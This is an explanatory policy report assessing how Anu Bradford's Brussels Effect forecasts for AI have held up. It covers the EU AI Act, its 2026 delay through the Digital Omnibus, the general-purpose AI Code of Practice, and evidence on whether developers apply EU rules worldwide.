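# Anu Bradford's forecasts that EU rules would shape AI worldwide, and how they have held up

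## What is the Brussels Effect, and what did Bradford forecast for AI?

The Brussels Effect is the power of the European Union (EU) to set worldwide standards through the size of its market, without the agreement of other states. A company that wants to sell to Europeans has to follow EU rules, and many companies find it easier to follow those rules everywhere than to run a separate business for Europe. The effect is named after Brussels, where the main EU institutions sit.

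Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term and set out the theory at length in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Her next book, *Digital Empires* (2023), compares how the United States, China and the EU govern technology.

### How the effect works

EU rules spread in two ways. In the de facto Brussels Effect, companies apply EU rules outside the EU because one standard is cheaper or simpler than several. In the de jure Brussels Effect, other governments adopt laws modelled on the EU's. The usual example of both is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Bradford noted in a December 2020 essay on Columbia Business School's website that many large companies from outside the EU follow the GDPR in all their operations. Governments have also copied it, though seldom in full. India's privacy law follows the GDPR closely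 in many ways but adds tough requirements to keep data inside the country. Bradford traced those requirements to China in *Digital Empires*, an interview with Hendrix (2023) for Tech Policy Press.

The de facto effect can contribute to the de jure one. Once a company has paid to meet EU rules, it has a reason to lobby its own government for the same rules, so that local competitors bear the same cost. Governments also copy EU laws for practical reasons, which Bradford (2021) laid out in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit. EU laws are precise and available in many languages, and the EU offers technical help to governments that want to copy them, so a small ministry can in effect leave the drafting to the EU.

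Bradford names five conditions that a government must meet to have this power, and she thinks that only the EU now meets them all. The first is a consumer market too large for companies to give up; the EU has about 450 million people. The second is regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write and enforce detailed rules, such as the data protection authorities that police the GDPR in each member state. The third is the political will to make the rules strict. The United States had the market and the institutions, but when the GDPR took effect Congress had passed no general privacy law.

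The fourth condition is that the rules apply to inelastic targets, meaning people or things that cannot move away. Consumers fit this condition because they mostly stay where they live, whereas capital can move to a country with looser rules. A company that moves its head office out of Europe must still follow the GDPR if it serves people there.

The next condition is non-divisibility, which means that the company must find it impractical or too costly to offer different versions in different markets. Bradford said that this condition explains the most in her theory, because it shows why companies keep to one standard in some fields and exploit looser rules in others. The obstacle may be technical. The GDPR requires "privacy by design", so engineers build the protections into a product from the start, and the strictest regulator ends up determining the default settings. The obstacle may also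 be scale, if making two versions would cost more than it saved. Sometimes a legal duty in one place forces a company to comply with it everywhere. Some companies could offer separate versions but would rather not tell customers elsewhere that they protect them less well than Europeans.

When all five conditions hold, the strictest regulator's rules prevail without it having to negotiate with anyone. The effect could fail if the EU loosens its rules, because companies would then have less to apply abroad. It could also fail if a company can cheaply keep its European product separate, because it could then limit even strict EU rules to that product.

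### The AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a general law on AI on 21 April 2021. The law, known as the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, on a timetable that the EU has since changed. It keeps the basic design of the proposal, which Brookings' *Machines learn that Brussels writes the rules* summed up as banning some uses of AI, regulating high-risk uses heavily, and regulating the rest lightly.

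The banned uses include manipulating people in ways that harm them and some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority ranks people by their behaviour. The law focuses mainly on high-risk uses. These are critical infrastructure, education, hiring and the management of workers, access to services such as loans, law enforcement, border control and the courts, according to *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation likely to have an impact* (Kahn, 2021), a Fortune report from the day of the proposal. For these uses the proposal required a risk assessment, good training data, logs that let an inspector trace a decision, detailed documentation and human oversight. Providers could often check their own compliance, according to *The Brussels effect* (2021), an article in The Economist, but penalties could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

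Lawmakers had sorted AI by its use, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, has no single use. The final law therefore adds separate duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Since 2025, a voluntary Code of Practice has given providers of these models a way to show that they comply.

### What Bradford expected in 2020 and 2021

The 2020 book appeared more than a year before the Commission's proposal, so it cannot count as a forecast about the AI Act. The summary on its website lists data privacy, consumer health and safety, environmental protection, antitrust and online hate speech as fields where Bradford traces EU influence, but does not list AI. The summary contains a general forecast that the EU's role in setting rules for the whole world is "likely to outlive its gradual economic decline".

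Bradford's first forecast about the AI Act itself seems to be the one she gave Kahn on the day of the proposal, that there were "likely to be instances where this will be the global standard". This is a modest claim, because it allows for other instances, perhaps most, where the EU's standard would stay in the EU. Bradford also guessed that the law would take about two years to pass, and it took more than three.

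Within days she added a warning, telling The Economist for *The Brussels effect* that the EU might find it harder to set worldwide rules for AI, or at least strict ones. Some algorithms do not need huge amounts of training data, and providers might decide that those were worth adapting specially for Europe. She also expected lobbyists, whom the GDPR's success had surprised, to fight harder this time.

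The point about data applies non-divisibility to AI. An algorithm is often more accurate the more data it learns from, so a company that trains a separate system for Europe may end up with two worse systems. By that reasoning, the largest models should be the hardest to divide. But this reasoning is incomplete, because a company can train one model for the whole world and still withhold a feature from European users, or add a safeguard only for them, without a second round of training.

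In a 2021 interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, Bradford gave her fullest account of why the Brussels Effect should last and what might end it. She accepted that the EU's share of the world economy will fall, but said, "I expect, however, that EU's regulatory power will outlive its pure economic might." Her main reasons concerned China, the obvious successor. She argued that regulatory capacity takes a long time to build, and that the appetite for strict rules depends more on income per head than on total output. By the time Chinese consumers are rich enough to want such rules, growth may have slowed so much that the government will not risk them. China also depends on exports, while importing markets set the standards. And when China does develop its own regulation, it often copies the EU.

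Her list of dangers follows the five conditions fairly closely:

- The EU's relative market size will shrink.
- Its regulatory capacity could weaken, through Brexit, through populist parties hostile to the EU, or relative to China's.
- Its willingness to write strict rules could fade, in particular if populists try to take powers back for the member states.
- Production could become easier to divide, through additive manufacturing (3D printing) or geo-blocking, which limits an online service by the user's location.
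- Hostility to globalisation could hinder treaties and so weaken the de jure effect.

She doubted that any of this would matter in the immediate future, and called it "highly plausible" that the EU's regulatory machinery would "simply hum along". Her list of dangers did not include direct pressure from Washington or a loss of nerve among mainstream European politicians worried about competitiveness, though she wrote about both four years later.

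In the interview, Bradford also gave an early version of her forecast about other governments. "While predictions are difficult", she said, she expected other jurisdictions to come to accept that an unrestrained free market carries serious dangers and needs regulation. She made an exception for China because the EU and China might share too little in parts of the digital economy for the EU to influence Chinese companies.

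### The forecasts of 2023

By 2023 the AI Act was close to passing and ChatGPT had made AI a public concern. In *Digital Empires*, Bradford placed the Act within a wider comparison of three regulatory models. The American model is market-driven and prioritizes free speech, the free internet and incentives to innovate. In China's state-driven model, technology is both a route to national power and a tool of political control. In the rights-driven European model, the government steps in to protect individuals and democratic institutions and to check the power of companies.

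Bradford applied this frame to AI in *The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs. Her statement about governments that is easiest to check is that Australia, Brazil, Canada and South Korea, among others, were moving away from the market-driven model and "increasingly emulating European digital regulations". She was describing a trend already under way in digital rules generally, not AI laws in particular. But she thought some governments would probably prefer voluntary guidance in the American style, and that authoritarian ones were drawn to China's model.

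Bradford's claim about companies is more cautious. She wrote that the EU "may shape global AI development" whether or not other governments copy its rules, because technology companies often apply those rules worldwide. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by other researchers, had already made this argument in detail. Bradford again pointed to data, arguing that developers who train their algorithms on European data would fall under the AI Act even outside Europe, and that to escape it they would have to build new algorithms without that data.

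The argument from training data is the weakest step in the essay. The AI Act applies to systems and models that a company puts on the EU market, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. Training on European data does not by itself bring a developer under the law. A company that sells in France has to comply even if it trains on no European data, while one that trains on European text but sells only in Texas faces little legal risk under the Act. The claim about companies can still hold without this argument, but only for the ordinary reasons for non-divisibility, such as cost and convenience. Bradford's illustration fits that reading better. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, threatened to pull ChatGPT out of the EU over the coming rules, then withdrew the threat within days. The episode shows how much the European market is worth to a developer, but not which rules OpenAI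 would apply in other countries.

On the United States, Bradford wrote that Washington "may abandon its techno-libertarian approach and embrace AI regulation", and so move closer to the EU. She gave three reasons:

- Support for regulation at home was reaching a tipping point, with Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joining lawmakers and the public.
- Washington might prefer to write rules jointly with the EU rather than have the EU regulate the American market through the Brussels Effect.
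- Both sides worried about China's growing influence, which gave them a motive to cooperate.

She also gave reasons for doubt, saying that rivalry with China could just as well persuade Washington to leave developers alone, that Congress was dysfunctional, and that technology companies lobbied hard. She was more pessimistic in a Project Syndicate interview, *Anu Bradford Says More…*, where she said that Americans wanted Congress to act on technology but that its failure to legislate seemed "unlikely to change any time soon". She was discussing privacy, platform liability and antitrust, but the obstacles were the same. In October 2023 she told Hendrix that transatlantic cooperation "may unravel to some extent" if Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

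Regulatory capacity, one of the five conditions, includes enforcement, and in the October interview Bradford called the EU's enforcement of the GDPR "deficient". Large technology companies treated the fines as a price of doing business, while small companies struggled with the cost of compliance, so the law had strengthened the companies it was meant to restrain. Hendrix asked whether the EU's newer digital laws, including the AI Act, might turn out to be a paper tiger. She thought it possible and "very dangerous". In January 2024 she told Rutledge (2024), in *Victory is hollow if the EU cannot actually entrench regulations*, that winning the contest of regulatory models means little unless the rules produce "concrete market outcomes". By that standard, a foreign law that borrows the AI Act's wording is weak evidence of success if nobody enforces either law.

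### The 2025 essay

After Trump returned to office, his administration set out to free American AI companies from regulation. Bradford responded in an August 2025 essay in The New York Times, which The Salt Lake Tribune also ran as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*. She argued that the US government could remove the rules at home, but American companies would still have to obey the rules of the markets they sell in. She noted that Apple and Microsoft broadly use the GDPR as their worldwide privacy standard, and wrote that the same phenomenon "could at least partly hold" for AI.

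Bradford now attached an explicit condition to her forecast. Europe could steer AI development worldwide "by holding its ground" against pressure from outside and within. The Trump administration was complaining about EU digital rules, and Europe risked further tariffs or the loss of American security guarantees. Inside the EU, a growing number of companies and lawmakers wanted to relax the AI rules. They were encouraged by the Draghi report, an influential review of European competitiveness that blamed burdensome regulation for holding back innovation. Bradford disagreed and blamed fragmented markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract talent. She noted that the EU had made no concessions on technology rules in its recent trade deal with the United States.

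She cited the Code of Practice as early evidence about companies. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were signing it, while Meta resisted. She wrote that signing could help signatories "streamline their policies around the world", which gives them a motive to comply worldwide but doesn't show that they had done so. On governments, she said that South Korea had passed "a version of the A.I. Act". She described Australia, Brazil, Canada and India only as working on laws to reduce the risks of AI, a looser standard than emulating the EU. She now wrote of an American "retreat from A.I. governance", and kept from her 2023 suggestion only the idea that individual states could use EU rules as a template, as California had done with privacy.

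### Four claims and their tests

Bradford's forecasts amount to four claims, some made more firmly than others. The firmest is that the Brussels Effect will last, but it has no end date, so a few bad years can count against it without refuting it. Her claims about companies and governments are difficult to test because both may act for reasons unrelated to the EU. A developer may test its models for dangerous behaviour worldwide because its own staff want to, and a parliament may regulate AI in hiring because its own voters complained. Such cases support Bradford only if the EU's rules influenced the decision.

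| Claim | How she put it | It succeeds if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance: the EU's regulatory power will outlast its relative economic decline | Prediction ("likely", "I expect") | The EU keeps and enforces strict AI rules, and companies and governments abroad still adjust to them | The EU gives up the strict rules under pressure, or keeps them and others stop following |
| Company: AI developers may carry EU rules into their worldwide operations | Possibility in 2023; by 2025 conditional on Europe standing firm | Developers give users outside the EU protections that they adopted because of EU law | Developers confine compliance to Europe, or withhold products there |
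| Government: other governments were turning from the US model towards EU-style digital rules | Statement of a current trend | The countries she named pass binding AI laws that borrow from the AI Act | They drop their bills, or settle for voluntary guidance |
| US: Washington might drop its hands-off approach and move closer to the EU on AI | Possibility, with reasons for doubt | Congress passes binding AI rules close to the EU's; state laws on the EU model would be a partial success | The federal government stays hands-off, or works against such rules at home and abroad |

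## Has the EU kept the strict AI rules that the forecasts assumed?

The EU has kept most of the AI Act but has postponed its strictest part. In July 2026, days before the main rules for high-risk systems were due to start, it moved them to December 2027. It left the duties for general-purpose AI models in place and added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Bradford's endurance claim depends on the EU keeping strict rules and enforcing them, so the delay leaves much of the claim untested.

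### The old timetable and the new one

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules set to apply in stages. The bans applied first, from 2 February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose AI models followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and border control. The rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, were due to apply from 2 August 2027.

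On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. To delay the original AI rules, the AI part had to pass before they started in August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, hoped to agree in late April but were still arguing over regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a political agreement in early May. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

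| Rules | Original start | Start now in law |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
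| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies more certainty, but the EU could still move the dates again.

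The delay also lets more high-risk systems avoid the requirements, because the Act exempts those already on the market when the rules start, unless the provider later changes their design significantly. If a company sells one unit of a hiring system in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. How much the exemption matters will depend on how regulators define a significant change, since companies update most AI software often.

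### What the EU weakened and what it added

The regulation keeps all the listed high-risk uses and the main duties that go with them. Most of the weakening is in less central parts of the law.

The largest exemption is for machinery. Most of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machines, and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. Neither change formally lowers protection, but both depend on rules that the Commission has yet to write.

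Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient now falls outside the definition, unless a failure would endanger people. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. Some concessions for small companies now extend to somewhat larger ones.

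The new ban covers more than the "nudification" apps it is usually named for. It applies to any system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also applies to general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers can comply by training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

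The regulation also gives more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The office now has sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the version that the Council of the EU (2026) published before signature, the office can inspect a company's premises, demand access to its systems and impose fines. It can also add daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

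Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and label deepfakes. New systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark their output in a form that software can detect. The Commission has issued guidelines on these duties, and there is a voluntary code on marking, according to the law firm COBALT's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. These duties are much lighter than the high-risk rules that were due on the same day.

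The Commission calls these changes simplification. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, a release on the May agreement reposted by the service 1848, it promised "safer and simpler rules for both citizens and businesses". Digital-rights groups had called the wider omnibus package a rollback when the Commission proposed it. The Commission's description fits the text of the AI regulation fairly well, because the core requirements survive. The critics have a better case on timing, because those requirements will apply later than planned. If an AI system unfairly rejects someone for a job in early 2027, that person will not have the protection that the original Act would have provided by then.

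### Why the EU changed the law

The official explanation for the delay is that Europe was not ready to apply the rules. The AI Act sets general requirements, such as that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust, and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. But the standards were late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. Lawmakers wrote in the regulation's preamble that keeping the 2026 date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs.

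This is a good reason for a delay, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what compliance meant. But it does not explain the weaker duty on staff knowledge or the carve-out for machinery. Lawmakers justified those changes by citing the burden on business and the overlap between laws, both themes of a much wider campaign.

That campaign owes a great deal to a report that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission in September 2024. Draghi argued that Europe was falling behind the United States in productivity, mainly because it had missed out on digital technology, and that burdensome regulation was part of the problem. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk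 rules, and two months later the Commission proposed one.

The AI Act was only one of the laws the Commission sought to change. By June 2026 it had put forward ten omnibus packages in response to a call from EU leaders, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The packages also covered farming, chemicals, cars and sustainability. American technology companies have little stake in most of those fields, so the EU would probably have reopened the AI Act even if the US government had said nothing.

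US officials publicly opposed strict tech regulation several times in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Commission shelved a proposed directive on liability for AI that same week, too soon for the speech to have been the cause. The trade deal that summer did not change the AI Act. On 24 November, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick openly offered lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium in exchange for changes to the EU's digital rules, but the Commission had already proposed the omnibus five days earlier. In December, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four other Europeans from entering the country. It objected to their part in policing online speech, which other EU laws cover.

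None of this rules out American influence, since the Commission knew what Washington wanted well before November. But the content of the regulation does not fit well with the idea that Washington dictated it. The largest American developers care most about the duties for general-purpose AI models, and the dates for those duties did not change. The AI Office also gained powers over the same companies. The carve-out for machinery, which helped to delay the agreement in April, matters a great deal to European manufacturers. American companies benefit from the delay to the high-risk rules, but so does everyone else who sells high-risk systems in Europe.

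American critics still object to the revised law. In September 2026, two months after the omnibus took effect, Nagrath (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act burdened American companies disproportionately, and urged Europe to simplify its rules. Earlier that month, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had played down the differences between Europe and the US (AFP, *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules*, 2026).

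The Brussels Effect may have become a political target because it became famous. Bradford has pointed out that members of Congress held hearings that criticised it. The power she described works without negotiation, but once American politicians had a name for it, they could attack it as a deliberate policy and put it on the agenda of trade talks. The name can hardly have been the main cause, though, because EU laws cost American companies money, and those companies would have complained to Washington anyway.

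The fame of the Brussels effect may also have done harm in Europe. *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets*, a paper from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, warned that lawmakers had become over-confident in the EU's influence and paid too little attention to good regulatory practice. The AI Act's history gives this some support, because lawmakers set a date for the high-risk rules before they had the standards and authorities to apply them.

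### Bradford's conditions and the dangers she listed

Of Bradford's five conditions, political will has weakened most. The EU's market did not shrink enough between 2024 and 2026 to explain a change of course, and European consumers are no more mobile than before. The omnibus also does little to change whether companies can cheaply separate their European products from those they sell elsewhere, since that depends on the companies themselves.

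Some political will to regulate remains, however. *The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026) described two opposing policies pursued at once. In her State of the EU speech in September 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen boasted that the omnibus proposals would save about €17 billion a year in administrative costs. Minutes later she announced a new law to protect children online and declared, "It is we who decide our rules, not Big Tech." European leaders seem to no longer want rules that burden European industry, but they still want rules that protect children or restrain foreign platforms.

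Regulatory capacity is the other weak point, and the late standards are only part of the problem. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, counted 315 bodies enforcing 171 EU digital laws under 597 overlapping mandates. In 2024 the German data protection authorities issued 416 fines, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Ireland's regulator, which leads on most of the large American platforms, dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. These figures mostly concern privacy, but the AI Act also relies on national authorities to oversee most high-risk systems. Zenner and Koomen also saw a conflict of interest in the Commission, which polices companies while courting the governments of their home countries.

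Bradford's 2021 list of dangers was therefore broadly right, since it included both weaker capacity and a fading willingness to write strict rules. But she was wrong about who would cause the trouble. She had worried most that populists would take powers back for the member states, whereas the omnibus came from a centrist Commission. McNamara, from the liberal group, and Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right group, steered it through Parliament. Kokalari defended it as a way to keep technology companies building in Europe, according to ComplexDiscovery. Populist parties did gain seats in the 2024 European election, which may have made deregulation easier to pass. But the law moved power from national authorities to the AI Office in Brussels, the opposite of what she had feared.

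### How Bradford revised her view

Bradford began to correct herself before the omnibus. In *A Response to Book Reviews* (2025), which answers reviews of *Digital Empires*, she admitted that she "never predicted the fundamental nature of the political change" in the United States. She had written the book while the Biden administration was moving closer to the EU, and had placed "considerable hope" in cooperation between them, which now looked out of reach.

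Bradford was just as worried about Europe. She wrote that since the Draghi report, the debate had shifted from protecting digital rights to asking whether Europe could afford them. She concluded that the greatest threat to the EU's digital power might come from its own "dwindling internal commitment" rather than from the United States. Her diagnosis was more precise than her 2021 list, and the omnibus proposal soon supported it.

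Bradford's most quoted revision is her remark that "the high-water mark of Europe's regulatory leadership is behind us", from the Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World*, an interview dated 4 March 2026. She mentions a speech that Canada's prime minister gave at Davos in January, so she must have spoken after that. She was reacting to the omnibus as the Commission had proposed it, before Parliament and the Council agreed on it and changed parts of it.

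In the interview, Bradford said that Europe's resolve had "wavered under US pressure and internal doubts". She accepted that some of the proposed changes were only postponements. But she worried that reopening the law so soon would damage the EU's credibility and send mixed signals to other governments drafting their own rules, and that enforcement would become less resolute. Still, in the longer version of the interview, published by Sogeti, a Capgemini company, she said, "I doubt Europe will retreat all the way".

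She also changed her account of how companies behave. She said they used to follow the strictest rules everywhere for simplicity, but "now the toughest standard might earn them punishment elsewhere". This matters more for her theory than the remark about the high-water mark, because her five conditions rest on the assumption that a company which over-complies abroad loses only some money or convenience. If the US government penalises a company for applying European rules at home, the company has a reason to make separate versions of its product even when that is expensive.

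These revisions weaken Bradford's claim that the EU's regulatory power will outlast its economic strength but don't refute it, because that power can last even after it has peaked. In 2021 she thought it highly plausible that the EU would keep regulating much as before, but by 2026 she was arguing that Europeans had to choose to do so. Her June 2026 article for a French journal, *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order*, makes the same argument. According to its abstract, Europe has a strong position but must be prepared to use it. By then she was also advising on policy, and the Capgemini interview introduces her as a special adviser to European leadership on technological sovereignty.

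### Does regulation hold Europe back?

Bradford's case against the omnibus depends on her claim that strict rules are not the main reason Europe has so few large technology companies. If they are, then loosening them is sensible and the Brussels Effect does Europeans too much economic harm. She still mostly blames the causes she named in her August 2025 essay, such as fragmented markets, and in the Capgemini interview she also cited underdeveloped capital markets and a cultural aversion to risk. Weakening the GDPR or the AI Act would fix none of these problems. In her reply to reviewers, though, she again conceded that the GDPR had favoured the largest companies.

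Her opponents point to the size of the gap. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, cites an estimate that information and communication services added six times as much to growth in the United States as in the EU between 2000 and 2019. The gap is real, but the dates support Bradford's case more than her critics', because the GDPR applied for less than two of those years and the AI Act for none. Older European rules may have done some of the damage, but we can't tell from this figure whether the AI Act will make things worse.

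The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, argued in testimony that regulation explains at least part of Europe's lag in technology, but that the lag also encourages regulation. It says European politicians regulate technology heavily because Europe has few technology companies of its own to object, and the cost falls mostly on Americans. If that is right, Europe's weakness in technology has helped sustain the Brussels Effect, and a stronger European AI industry would lobby against strict rules. The July 2025 letter from Airbus, Mistral and others suggests that this lobbying has already begun.

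Bradford says that regulation is not the core reason for Europe's lag, and ICLE says that it is at least part of the reason. Both could be true. The evidence seems to favour Bradford on the past, because the lag began before the disputed laws existed. It is much less conclusive about the AI Act, because no company has yet had to follow the act's most expensive rules.

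## Do AI companies apply EU rules outside Europe?

An AI developer that wants European customers can build one product to EU rules and sell it everywhere, or make a separate version for Europe. Bradford's claim about companies holds only if developers often choose a single product. The largest developers seem to use one set of safety procedures in all their markets, but they began building those procedures before the AI Act passed. European law has changed some features and delayed some models, but mostly only in Europe.

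### One version or two

A developer selling in Europe pays to comply there whether or not it applies EU rules elsewhere. Its choice therefore depends on whether a separate version for other markets would cost more than applying the rules to everyone. Applying them more widely takes extra work and may also reduce sales if the compliant product is slower or less capable.

An example with invented numbers shows why a company might apply an EU rule worldwide. Suppose a developer spends $500 million to train a general-purpose AI model, and an EU rule restricting the training data makes the model slightly worse, which would lose the developer $60 million in sales outside Europe. To avoid that loss, it would have to train a second model without the restriction for another $500 million, so it is better off selling the compliant model everywhere.

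The other company sells a hiring tool to 200 customers in Europe and 800 elsewhere. Following the EU's rules costs $20,000 a year per customer for testing, documentation and human oversight, so doing this for the 800 customers outside Europe would cost $16 million a year. Keeping a separate European configuration costs only $1 million a year, because the company's engineers already adapt the tool for each customer. The company will comply only in Europe unless the cost of compliance falls below $1,250 a year per customer.

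The model developer would also make two versions of its app if the rule applied to the app rather than the model. Switching off a feature for Europeans might cost $2 million, while switching it off worldwide might lose $30 million in sales. A developer can therefore follow some EU rules everywhere and others only in Europe.

### What researchers expected in 2022

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected companies to apply parts of the AI Act worldwide. They thought this most likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers, certain legal technology and some systems that categorise people by biometric data. One reason was what they called "early forking", where a rule changes a basic feature early in development, so a company that wants two versions has to maintain two sets of technology from then on. They thought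 the effect less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, because those markets are more regional.

The Commission's draft placed no duties on general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. But Siegmann and Anderljung thought developers might build these models to meet EU requirements anyway, so that products based on them would comply by default.

Alex Engler expected a more limited effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022). He expected manufacturers to follow the rules for AI in physical products worldwide, because a factory saves money by making one version. He also thought a platform such as LinkedIn would struggle to treat Europe separately, since its algorithms learn from a network of users that crosses borders. But a company that builds hiring tools from local data could easily comply in Europe alone. It might keep logs everywhere,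 because the code costs little to reuse, and still skip human oversight outside Europe. Engler expected websites worldwide to tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice is easier than running a separate chatbot for Europeans.

The two forecasts mostly agree but differ somewhat on software for managing employees. Engler was unsure about this software because a vendor might simply charge more for a European version. After the final law added duties for general-purpose models, the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would generally comply with the Act even in the United States.

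### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. In August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed.

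Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (ITPro, *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). He also said the Code would "throttle" the development of advanced AI in Europe (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta must still obey the Act. It later signed a separate code on marking AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had joined by the end of July 2026 (European Commission, 2026). So Meta seems to have objected to the terms of the first code rather than to EU codes in general.

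Bradford cited companies' signatures on the EU code of practice as early evidence for her claim, but the companies had good reasons to sign that were unrelated to their business outside Europe. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

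### Whether signatories follow the Code worldwide

Some of the Code's measures would be hard for developers to confine to Europe. The safety chapter requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking the most serious risks from its models. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Doing this only for its European business would make little sense. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe, Americans who use the same model also benefit.

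But EU law may not be the reason for these measures. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, before the AI Act passed. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). OpenAI may have changed its work to fit the Code, or only described how its existing work matched the Code's requirements.

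American developers also face pressure at home. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI made safety commitments to the White House that include independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Some US states have safety laws for the most advanced models. A safety measure that a developer adopted worldwide in 2026 could therefore have several causes, and it is hard to tell how much the EU contributed.

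The duty to publish a summary of a model's training data is easier to trace to the EU. Anyone can read a summary once it is online, so compliance in Europe automatically benefits people elsewhere. But large developers have been avoiding this duty, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

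### Models and features that stopped at Europe's border

Some developers have released models late in Europe, or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest share in the EU, at about 26% of its releases. The models it held back included multimodal versions of Llama 3, which handle images as well as text, according to ActuIA (2026).

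Regulation seemed to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases GovAI found across both markets, but this was mostly data protection law. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Their finding is only weak evidence that the Act is harmless, because its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the EU could not yet enforce them.

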